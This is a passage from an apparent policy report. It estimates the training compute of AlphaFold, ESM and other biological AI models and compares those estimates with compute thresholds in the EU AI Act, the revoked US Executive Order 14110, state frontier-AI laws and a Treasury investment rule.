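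Training xTrimoPGLM-100B took more compute than training AlphaFold 2 mainly because it processed about 400 times as many amino acids. AlphaFold 2 has about a thousandth as many parameters as ESM3, but it reuses them so heavily that it needs about as much computation per amino acid as the largest language models. Its initial training phase took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for 2.56 billion amino acids, or 7 × 10^11 FLOP per amino acid. The figure is 6 × 10^11 for xTrimoPGLM-100B and 9 × 10^10 for ESM-2 15B. If DeepMind's chips ran at 10% utilisation instead of the assumed 40%, AlphaFold 2's figure would fall to about 2 × 10^11, still twice that of ESM-2.

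Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models. It compared the four largest models of each type at each point in time. Only 163 of the 361 models in its dataset had compute estimates, so the gap is a rough average. The gap between individual models is often larger. By central estimates, xTrimoPGLM-100B took about 15 times as much compute as AlphaFold 3, and ESM3 took about 27 times as much. ESM-2 15B took between 17 and 30 times as much as AlphaFold 2.

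The shortage of structures may matter less in future, because developers can also train on predicted ones. Biohub's new atlas contains 1.1 billion predicted structures, about 5,000 times as many as the laboratory structures Epoch AI counted. These predictions include errors from the model that made them, so they can't fully replace laboratory data, but they would allow much longer training runs.

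### Structure predictors that start from a language model

ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, predicts structures as AlphaFold 2 does but without an alignment. It passes a single sequence through ESM-2, which learned similar evolutionary patterns from about 60 million sequences. According to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, a folding module then uses a simplified version of AlphaFold 2's network to turn ESM-2's output into atom coordinates. Predictions are faster because ESM-2 did most of the work of extracting evolutionary patterns during training.

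ESMFold therefore has two compute figures:

- **The folding module alone: probably no more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.** This is AlphaFold 2's central estimate, used as a rough ceiling because Meta followed AlphaFold's training procedure with a simpler network.
- **The folding module and the language model: about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.** The public version uses an ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters. At 1 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 1.8 × 10^22 for that model alone.

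The second figure is about seven times the first. Neither includes the compute used to make the about 13 million AlphaFold predictions that Meta added to the laboratory structures in ESMFold's training data.

The gap is probably wider for ESMFold2, the structure predictor in Biohub's 2026 release. It uses the 6-billion-parameter ESM C, whose parameters stay fixed while the folding part trains. Training ESM C alone took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, about six times AlphaFold 3's central estimate and 80 times AlphaFold 2's. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* gives no compute figure for the folding part. If that part took as much as AlphaFold 3, the total would be about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

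Biohub says that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 acceptably predicted 50% of complexes of antibodies bound to their targets from single sequences, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3 with alignments. Both figures have a margin of two percentage points, so this could be a tie. With alignments, ESMFold2 reached 53%. Neurohive also reports that ESMFold2's folding quality rose steadily with each multiplication of the language model's training compute, which gives developers a reason to train larger language models even if they only want better structure predictions.

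A regulator could classify ESMFold2 as a small or large training run, depending on whether it includes the compute used to train ESM C. The same question arises for many academic projects. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models adapt an existing model, and 58 of those start from a version of ESM-2. If regulators counted the base model's full training compute toward each adaptation, a project that needed a few days on one chip could appear in a register as a run of 10^22 FLOP or more. If they counted only the new training, ESMFold2 would look much smaller, even though building it required training ESM C first.

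### Training for less

Some researchers are trying to match older protein language models with much less compute. AMPLIFY, released in 2024, comes in versions with 120 million and 350 million parameters. ProtModernBERT, which Martínez and colleagues trained at the company Multiverse Computing, has 140 million parameters and borrows recent improvements from text models, such as faster attention. They report these figures:

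| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving with ProtModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| ProtBERT (420 million parameters) | 6.0 × 10^21 | 90% |
| AMPLIFY-350M | 4.6 × 10^21 | 87% |
| AMPLIFY-120M | 1.6 × 10^21 | 64% |
| ESM-2 150M | 9 × 10^20 | 36% |
| ProtModernBERT | 5.8 × 10^20 | – |

Martínez and colleagues put the saving at up to 80–90% compared with ProtBERT and AMPLIFY-120M, but their figures support that only for ProtBERT. Their total for ProtModernBERT is also hard to reconcile with the other details they give. The 6ND rule gives 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP for 140 million parameters and 137 billion tokens, while the hardware method gives 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP for 96 A100s running for 20 hours at the reported 48% utilisation. If the hardware figure is right, ProtModernBERT took slightly more compute than the small ESM-2. All three totals are still below AlphaFold 2's central estimate.

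ProtModernBERT ranked the effects of mutations about as well as ProtBERT. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.373 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.376 for ProtBERT. The small ESM-2 scored 0.387 and was also generally better at predicting local features of protein structure. Martínez and colleagues have not released their code or trained model, and they warn that they did not measure how much the results vary between runs.

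Serrano and colleagues trained a model with 35 million parameters for one hour on a single H100, which comes to about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP by either method. Its perplexity, roughly the number of amino acids among which its prediction for a gap is split, was 11.43 (lower is better). Published scores are 10.98 for ESM-2 15B and 10.81 for xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took about 400,000 times as much compute as the small model. They conclude that training soon reaches a plateau that larger models barely improve on.

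This result does not show that large protein models are a waste of compute. Serrano and colleagues did not test whether their small model was as useful for other tasks, and EvolutionaryScale found that each larger version of ESM C was better at identifying which amino acids touch in the folded protein. Serrano and colleagues also made some implausible projections. They put the best model size for a budget of 10^17 FLOP at about 50 billion parameters, but a model that large could be trained on only about 330,000 amino acids with that budget, or around a thousand proteins.

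ESM C gives a more realistic idea of the savings in training compute. EvolutionaryScale says that its 600-million-parameter version approaches the performance of ESM-2 15B, which has 25 times as many parameters. The smaller model took 2.17 × 10^22 FLOP to train, compared with 5–9 × 10^22 for ESM-2 15B, a saving of only two- to fourfold. EvolutionaryScale deliberately trained the smaller model on more data than was efficient for its size, which increased training compute but produced a model that needs much less compute to run.

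## Checking the tools against the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds

Every structure predictor and protein language model with a known compute figure took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts them all below the thresholds lawmakers have set for general AI models. AlphaFold 2 took about 3,000 times less compute than the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 30,000 times less than the 10^26 threshold in three American state laws. The largest biological models are much closer, with the DNA model Evo 2 only about five times below the European threshold. A rule that counted compute broadly could bring Evo 2 up to that threshold, but not AlphaFold 2. The European threshold also applies only to general-purpose models, which is a second reason it doesn't cover these tools.

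### What each threshold triggers

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model whose training compute exceeds the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Heim and Koessler cite Articles 52 and 55 for the resulting duties. They also mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute among its criteria for "critical AI", which would face stricter requirements.

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), the US order that has since been revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. It counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not have avoided the threshold by training with integers. The figure was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of 100,000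 H100s in one data centre. The 2,080 H100s that NVIDIA used for its fastest AlphaFold 2 reproduction have about a fiftieth of that speed.

California's governor vetoed one compute-based bill in 2024 but signed another, SB 53, in September 2025. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarizes the law, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one has to publish a transparency report, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own use of the models. These large developers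 face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no specific safety standards. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A university group that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP would mainly have to give the state a high-level report, and could continue its research.

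New York adopted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Both use the same 10^26 definition, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois also requires yearly audits by independent third parties. All three laws apply to developers anywhere whose models are available to people in those states. A recent Trump administration order set up a voluntary federal regime for frontier models. It gives no compute figure and leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

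When the AI company Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the threshold might not cover some powerful models. In June 2026 it published a framework, written mainly for the US federal government, with a lower threshold of 10^25 and a minimum company size (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the same figures. Under the framework, developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The framework also lists ways for an agency to block the release of dangerous models, but it would not stop anyone from training them.

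| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Further condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | General-purpose model | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Unclear for narrow models | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Foundation model; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report, incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework |
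| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Frontier model | Transparency reports, safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Frontier model | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending a year | Safety framework, risk reports, independent evaluation, security programme |

### How far below the thresholds the tools are

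The margin is each threshold divided by a model's training compute. The table uses the developers' own total where they published one, and a central estimate otherwise. ESMFold2's figure includes the compute used to train the language model it starts from, plus the compute for its folding part, which is assumed to equal AlphaFold 3's.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^25 | Times below 10^26 |
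|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| OpenFold3, second preview | 3.5 × 10^22 | 290 | 2,900 |
| AlphaFold 3 (provisional) | 4 × 10^22 | 250 | 2,500 |
| ESM-2 15B | 5–9 × 10^22 | 110–200 | 1,100–2,000 |
| ESMFold2 with ESM C | 2.8 × 10^23 | 36 | 360 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 17 | 170 |
| ESM3 98B | 1.07 × 10^24 | 9 | 93 |
| Evo 2 40B (DNA, provisional) | 2 × 10^24 | 5 | 50 |
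| DeepSeek-R1 (general language model) | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 | 25 |

The AlphaFold estimates are uncertain, but not by enough to put either model over a threshold. Even if DeepMind's chips had run at full speed throughout, AlphaFold 2's training compute would be 1,300 times smaller than 10^25 FLOP, and AlphaFold 3's about 70 times smaller. Evo 2 comes closest, but its true training compute would have to be five times the total given to reach the European threshold of 10^25.

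Leading general models are above these thresholds or close to them. xAI's Grok-3, which passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, took at least 33,000 times as much compute to train as AlphaFold 2 and at least 50 times as much as Evo 2. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80. As of July 2026, only a handful had passed that threshold, according to Mondaq.

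Some well-known models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. In February 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів*. The state laws would not cover a model of that size.

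A lower threshold might still miss some capable general models. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a model that the information company Thomson Reuters made by retraining Qwen3.5-397B, an open general model. In the developers' own tests it averaged 78.5%, compared with 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 73.0% for the original Qwen model. The tests lean towards law and tax, and Thomson was much weaker than Opus at coding. The final training run lasted three weeks, and the team never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that gives:

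368 chips × 1,814,400 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at peak

At 40% utilisation, Thomson's training run took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as xTrimoPGLM-100B. This excludes the compute used to train its base model, Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the 6ND rule it would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Thomson is therefore quite possibly below that threshold even with its base model included. The largest biological models and some competitive general models thus used similar amounts of training compute, while AlphaFold used far less.

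### What counts as training compute

These margins cover each model's main training, and a regulator might count more. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models use the same hardware formula as the AlphaFold estimates above. A developer that knows its actual chip utilisation can enter that figure in the formula, but one that assumes 40% could greatly overestimate its compute, because structure predictors use their chips so inefficiently. At 40%, the estimate for OpenFold's 44 A100s would be 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about seven times AlphaFold 2's central estimate. Even at 100% utilisation, OpenFold's total would be about 1/180 of the 10^25 threshold.

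The US order unusually defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Storing a value in memory is an assignment, and AlphaFold spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory, so this definition could raise its count. But even if the chips made ten assignments for every arithmetic operation, AlphaFold 2's total would be about 1/3,000 of the 10^26 threshold.

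Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler suggest that the drafters wanted to account for improvements made after the main run, which can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would leave fine-tuning out, partly because it usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in the large cases they know of. AlphaFold 2 is an exception because its fine-tuning took more than half as long as its initial phase, but the estimate of 3 × 10^21 FLOP already includes that fine-tuning.

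**Synthetic data.** AlphaFold 2 trained partly on an earlier network's predictions for about 350,000 sequences, a technique called distillation. The cost of those predictions can be estimated from AlphaFold 2's initial training phase, which took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for about 10 million protein fragments:

1.9 × 10^21 ÷ 10 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP per fragment

350,000 × 1.9 × 10^14 ≈ 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP

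This is about 2% of AlphaFold 2's total. A prediction takes less compute than a training step because it doesn't adjust the parameters, but whole proteins are often longer than the training fragments, and the network makes several passes over each one. Allowing ten times as much compute for each prediction raises the total for predictions to 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP. If the network that made the predictions also took 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, the full count for AlphaFold 2 is about 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 1,500 times smaller than the 10^25 threshold.

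DeepMind would have had to predict about 5 billion structures, 15,000 times as many as it did, for the synthetic data alone to reach 10^25 FLOP at the higher rate. Later projects have used more predicted structures. Meta trained ESMFold partly on about 13 million AlphaFold predictions, which took between 2.5 × 10^21 and 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP at the same two rates. At the higher rate, making those predictions took more compute than training ESMFold and its language model together. Even with everything included, the European threshold is at least 220 times ESMFold's total.

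Biohub's 2026 atlas has 1.1 billion predicted structures. Producing that many with AlphaFold 2 would take between 2 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Biohub's own predictor can work without alignments and probably needs less. Still, if a future structure predictor trained on a billion new predictions, the compute counted toward the thresholds could be much larger than that of the training run alone, and might come within a factor of five of 10^25 FLOP. The total would depend heavily on whether laboratories had to count predictions that someone else had made and published. If they did, every group that downloaded the atlas for training would report the same computation again.

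A failed training run contributes nothing to the released model unless its developers reuse the weights or the data, so the most natural reading of Recital 111 excludes it from the model's total compute. A stricter regulator might include it, reasoning that developers learn from their failures. If failed runs counted, DeepMind would have needed the equivalent of about 3,300 complete training runs to bring AlphaFold 2's total to 10^25 FLOP. At $75,000 to $200,000 per run on rented A100s, they would cost $250 million to $670 million. AlphaFold 3 would reach the threshold after about 250 runs, or about 70 if the highest estimate of its compute is right.

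There are few public figures for how much developers spend before the final run. Thomson is an extreme case. Its final run cost less than $450,000 in chip time, while Chen and colleagues put the whole project at about $40 million, roughly 89 times as much. The project total includes staff, outside experts and suppliers, so the ratio for compute alone must be lower. Multiplying AlphaFold 3's central estimate by 89 gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the European threshold, although the highest estimate would cross it. The largest biological models would reach 10^25 FLOP with much smaller multiples, five times the final run for Evo 2 and a little over nine times for ESM3. A developer could plausibly use that much compute on experiments and failed attempts.

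The table above counts ESM C's training towards ESMFold2. Under the same rule, a group that adapts Evo 2 to a new task would count the 2 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Evo 2 as well as its own training. ESMFold2 and the adapted Evo 2 would both still be under 10^25 FLOP, but a scientific tool built on a large text model might not be, because the base model may already exceed that threshold. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which cites Wharton, California's count also includes the compute used for fine-tuning and later modifications.

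### The generality test

The European threshold applies only to general-purpose models, which the AI Act defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rough indicator in the Commission's guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or make images or video from text.

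AlphaFold 3's central estimate is below 10^23 FLOP, but its highest estimate is above it, so the compute part of the indicator might not exclude it. The second part does, because AlphaFold 2 and 3 output the positions of atoms and cannot generate text or images. No amount of extra training on protein structures would change this, so even a structure predictor trained with 10^26 FLOP would lack the abilities in the indicator. In Europe, the 3,000-fold margin is a second reason to exclude AlphaFold-class tools.

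Protein language models are a little harder to classify. ESM C, xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Evo 2 all took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. They generate strings of letters, but the letters stand for amino acids or DNA bases, so it is hard to call the output language in the ordinary sense. A model that combined protein design with answers in English would be different, because it would also generate ordinary language. The indicator is only a guide, and the Act's broader definition applies in difficult cases.

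Other rules have weaker versions of the test, or none:

- **The 2023 US order** defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. AlphaFold 2, with 93 million parameters, fails on size alone. ESM3 has 98 billion, but its data are all about proteins. However, the Federal Register text of the interim reporting rule refers to "any model" above 10^26, so a narrow model of that size might have had to report.
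- **California's SB 53** covers foundation models, a term usually reserved for models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. A structure predictor would have a good argument for exemption, but no existing one needs it. Even ESMFold2, counted with its language model, is about 360 times below the threshold.
- **Anthropic's proposal** has a test of company size where the EU has a test of generality. A university could train a structure predictor of any size without being covered. Google, which owns DeepMind and also trains the Gemini models, would almost certainly qualify as a covered developer.

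Once a company is covered, some of its duties under Anthropic's framework extend to smaller models. In its six-monthly risk report, the company would have to discuss every model it offers to outside users, in each of the four risk categories. DeepMind offers AlphaFold 3 to researchers through a public website, so Google might have to discuss the model's relevance to biological weapons, even though its training compute is 250 times below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. This would be a light burden of a few pages in a report.

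California may also stop relying on a single compute figure. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopted such standards without a compute threshold, companies that build structure predictors would need an exemption based on what their models do.

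## Checking the tools against the 10^23 threshold for biological sequence data

The 2023 US executive order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 33 times less compute than this, and training AlphaFold 3 about 2.5 times less. AlphaFold 3 would exceed the threshold if a regulator counted the operations its chips could have performed instead of those they performed. ESM-2 15B is close to the threshold, and at least four larger biological models are over it. The Commerce Department left the biological threshold out of the regulation it proposed in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Treasury rule on foreign investment uses the same wording with a higher threshold.

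### The wording

Section 4.2(b) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, set interim thresholds of more than 10^26 training operations for "any model" and more than 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". After consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Commerce was to replace both thresholds with more detailed technical conditions and then update those conditions regularly.

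A biological sequence is a string of letters that stand for the amino acids in a protein or the bases in DNA or RNA. The order's list of definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), includes "omics" and "synthetic biology" but not "biological sequence data" or "primarily". "Primarily" most obviously means more than half of the training data, but a developer could measure the share in tokens, database entries or compute spent on each kind of data, and get different answers.

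The duties applied to "companies" developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. A separate requirement to report computing clusters covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". The narrower word looks deliberate, so a university could have argued that its models were exempt. The exemption would have been large, because universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models, according to Epoch AI's 2026 survey.

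The order also defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on "broad data". A model trained primarily on biological sequences has narrow data almost by definition, so if it had to meet this requirement too, the biological threshold would have covered almost no models. It makes more sense to read the interim sentence on its own, as covering any model that meets its compute and data criteria.

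A company covered by this threshold had the same reporting duties as one covered by the general threshold. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the company's report had to include any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or acquire biological weapons. Epoch AI noted in its 2024 study of the threshold that most developers of biological sequence models let anyone download the weights (the trained parameters). Many of these developers would therefore have had little to report about protecting the weights.

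### Why biology had a lower threshold

The order doesn't explain either figure, but its other provisions show its drafters' concern about biology. Section 4.4 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess which types of AI model might present such risks, and the Department of Defense to commission a study that included models trained on biological data. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* observed that the lower threshold would put biological models under more oversight than general-purpose systems.

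Another reason is that biological models are small. Even Evo 2, the largest with a known compute figure, used about 1/44 of the general threshold of 10^26, so none of them would have reached it. In 2024 Epoch AI compared xTrimoPGLM-100B, then the largest biological model in its data, to GPT-3, a general language model released three years earlier.

Protein and DNA models also use nearly all of their training compute on biological data, while general models use most of theirs on text unrelated to biology. Hopkins argues in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that this data may give biological models more concerning biological capabilities than much larger general models have. She adds that general models mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm, while some biological models could also make that harm more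 severe.

The drafters may also have wanted to exempt most existing models and cover the next generation. ESM-2 15B, one of the largest American biological models when the order came out, was trained with slightly less than 10^23 FLOP by the better estimate, and no general model was known to have passed 10^26. This motive is only an inference from the numbers, and xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained in China, was already over the biological threshold.

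### The models one by one

The table uses the same compute figures as before, except for Evo 2. Hopkins gives its training compute as 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which agrees with the 6ND estimate.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | 0.03 | Protein structures, with sequence alignments |
| OpenFold3, second preview | 3.5 × 10^22 | 0.35 | Structures of complexes, with alignments |
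| AlphaFold 3 (provisional) | 4 × 10^22 | 0.4 | Structures of complexes, with alignments |
| ESM-2 15B | 5–9 × 10^22 | 0.5–0.9 | Protein sequences |
| ESM C 6B | 2.37 × 10^23 | 2.4 | Protein sequences |
| ESMFold2 with ESM C | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.8 | Protein sequences, then structures |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 | Protein sequences |
| ESM3 98B | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 | Protein sequences, structures and functions |
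| Evo 2 40B | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 | DNA sequences |

**AlphaFold 2** would fall below the threshold by a factor of 13 even if DeepMind's chips had run at full speed throughout training. Reproductions of AlphaFold 2 are less clear-cut if a regulator counts the operations the chips could have performed at full speed. By that count, the initial training phase of NVIDIA's fastest reproduction comes to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding fine-tuning in the same proportion as in DeepMind's run would bring the total to about 1.1 × 10^23, just over the threshold, even though the network and the useful arithmetic are essentially the same as DeepMind's.

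**AlphaFold 3** is below the threshold by its central estimate of 4 × 10^22 FLOP but above it by its peak total of 1.4 × 10^23, so its status also depends on which figure the order counts. The order's wording supports the lower one. It refers to "theoretical maximum computing capacity" for computing clusters, but to the computing power used in training for models. If the drafters had wanted peak figures for models, they could have used the cluster wording for both.

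The order also counted assignments, such as storing a value in memory, as operations. This made no practical difference at the 10^26 threshold, but at 10^23, AlphaFold 3 would cross the threshold with 1.5 assignments for every arithmetic operation. With ten assignments per arithmetic operation, it would reach 4.4 × 10^23, while AlphaFold 2 would reach only 3.3 × 10^22.

**ESM-2 15B** is too close to the 10^23 threshold for outsiders to tell whether it exceeds it, because the 6ND and hardware estimates fall on different sides. The model was trained on protein sequences, so the threshold applies and only its compute is uncertain.

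ESM C, xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Evo 2 all exceed the threshold by more than a factor of two. Counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation would halve their totals but leave all four above the threshold. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal counted the multiplication and addition as two operations, as the 6ND rule does.

ESMFold2 exceeds the threshold only because of the language model it starts from. If its folding part took about as much compute as AlphaFold 3, that part alone would be below 10^23 FLOP. The order didn't explain how to treat a model built on another one, and it didn't mention synthetic data. Making a billion structure predictions with AlphaFold 2 would take more than 10^23 FLOP, so a structure predictor trained on them could cross the threshold if its developer had to count that compute.

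### Is AlphaFold trained on sequence data?

AlphaFold 2 learned from both sequences and structures, so whether its data are "primarily" sequences depends on what one counts.

In the initial phase of training, an alignment of 128 sequences across 256 positions contained 32,768 letters. The matching structure had about eight heavy atoms per amino acid, each with three coordinates, or roughly 6,100 numbers. By this crude count, there was about five times as much sequence data as structure data. The model was also trained to fill in hidden letters, as many protein language models are, which also suggests that it was trained mainly on sequence data.

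But AlphaFold 2 learned to predict structures, which were far scarcer than sequences. Policy experts often treat the two types of data as separate. In testimony to the House, Pannu (2025), a biosecurity researcher who carried out Evo 2's safety evaluation, defined biological AI models as those trained on "biological sequence, structure, function or imaging data". If sequence data included structures, she would not need to list them separately. Epoch AI's 2024 study is less helpful because it includes AlphaFold 2 among biological sequence models and lists it under both types of data.

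The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, and under it AlphaFold-class tools would be exempt whatever their size. A cautious company would still have asked the Commerce Department before relying on that reading. AlphaFold 2 doesn't need the exemption, and AlphaFold 3 would need it only if the regulator counted operations generously. AlphaFold 3 also has a somewhat stronger case for exemption than AlphaFold 2 because it does much less computation on alignments.

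The classification of ESMFold2 again depends on whether regulators count its base model, ESM C. If they do, about 85% of ESMFold2's compute was used to train on protein sequences. If they don't, only the new training counts, which is mostly on structures and probably below the threshold anyway. ESM3 was trained on sequences, structures and functions together, so its developer could have questioned whether it was covered, despite its size.

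### The 2024 study and the gap it found

Epoch AI studied the threshold while the order was still in force. It collected nearly a hundred biological sequence models from model-sharing sites, benchmark rankings, published surveys and past structure-prediction contests, and plotted the training compute of 46 systems released from 2018 to 2023. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded 10^23. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, so modest growth in compute would have put several of them over it.

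That one model came from China, so the Commerce Department's later proposal, which covered only people and organisations in the United States or formed under its laws, would have excluded it. The biological threshold may therefore not have applied to any publicly known American model in the first months of the order. It applied much more clearly to ESM3, which an American company announced in June 2024.

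Epoch AI also found a gap in the wording: a general model trained on a lot of biological data could fall outside the biological threshold if most of its data were something else. The language model Galactica-120B took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included large protein and gene databases. But most of the data was text, so its developer probably didn't have to report it. Another example was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that researchers had adapted with instructions about proteins.

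The gap could be much larger than these examples. At an average of 200 amino acids each, the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in the main public databases come to:

7 × 10^9 sequences × 200 tokens = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP is typically trained on around 10 trillion tokens. If that data included every known protein sequence once, proteins would make up only 14% of it. Training on them would take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 14 times the biological threshold and more than all of ESM3's training. The order still would not have required a report, because the model's data would not be primarily biological and its total compute would be well below 10^26 operations.

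A company could have avoided the threshold by adding unrelated text to its training data. If the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B had mixed slightly more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text into its trillion tokens of protein data, proteins would have made up less than half of the data. Training compute would have roughly doubled to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still about 80 times below the general threshold. The added text might have made the model worse at protein tasks without necessarily making it less concerning.

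Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, which the youth advocacy group sent to the Commerce Department, raised the same problem. Suppose 60% of one model's data is biological and 40% of another's, but the second model has twice as much data. The second is trained on a third more biological data, yet only the first is "primarily" biological. Encode Justice suggested either setting a percentage or replacing the ratio with a fixed amount of biological data. It acknowledged that neither is perfect. A percentage would still have the problem in the example, while a fixed amount could become outdated as developers find ways to make better use of the same data.

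The gap matters less for the leading general models, which have since passed 10^26 operations, so their developers would have had to report them under the general threshold. It would still matter for the many capable models below that threshold.

### What became of the threshold

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, with follow-up questions that companies would have to answer within 30 days (Federal Register, 2024).

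The proposed regulation included only the 10^26 threshold. The accompanying discussion mentioned the 10^23 figure and deferred biological models to "a separate survey", without giving a date. The biological threshold therefore remained in the order but was not part of the planned permanent system.

The notice doesn't explain the separation, but a combined rule would have been harder to describe as a burden only on large companies. The department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and concluded that small organisations would not be significantly affected. That conclusion is reasonable at 10^26 operations, but a small biotech company could afford a run of 10^23, which costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental rate and probably less than $1 million by Epoch AI's estimate.

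The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order. In a second order, dated 23 January 2025 and reproduced by CounselStack, he told officials to review all regulations and other actions taken under the revoked order. Evo 2 came out the following month. Its developers had almost certainly done much of the training while the threshold was still in force.

After the order ended, the phrase "primarily biological sequence data" remained in a Treasury Department rule on American investment in Chinese technology. The Treasury published the rule in November 2024 under a separate order, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. According to the law firm Robinson Cole, the rule bans certain investments in companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the data are primarily biological sequences. Investors must also notify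 the Treasury about certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, whatever the type of training data, according to LexBlog.

If the rule covered an investment in BioMap Research, the company behind xTrimoPGLM-100B, whether it could go ahead would depend on the model's training compute. By the 6ND estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the investment would be allowed but would need a notification. The hardware estimate of about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP is right at the level where a ban begins. The investor would need the company's training records to know which applied. The rule restricts investors and does not require American laboratories to report on their models.

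By late 2026 the federal government had turned to controls on physical DNA and on laboratory work. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026, describes two new policies:

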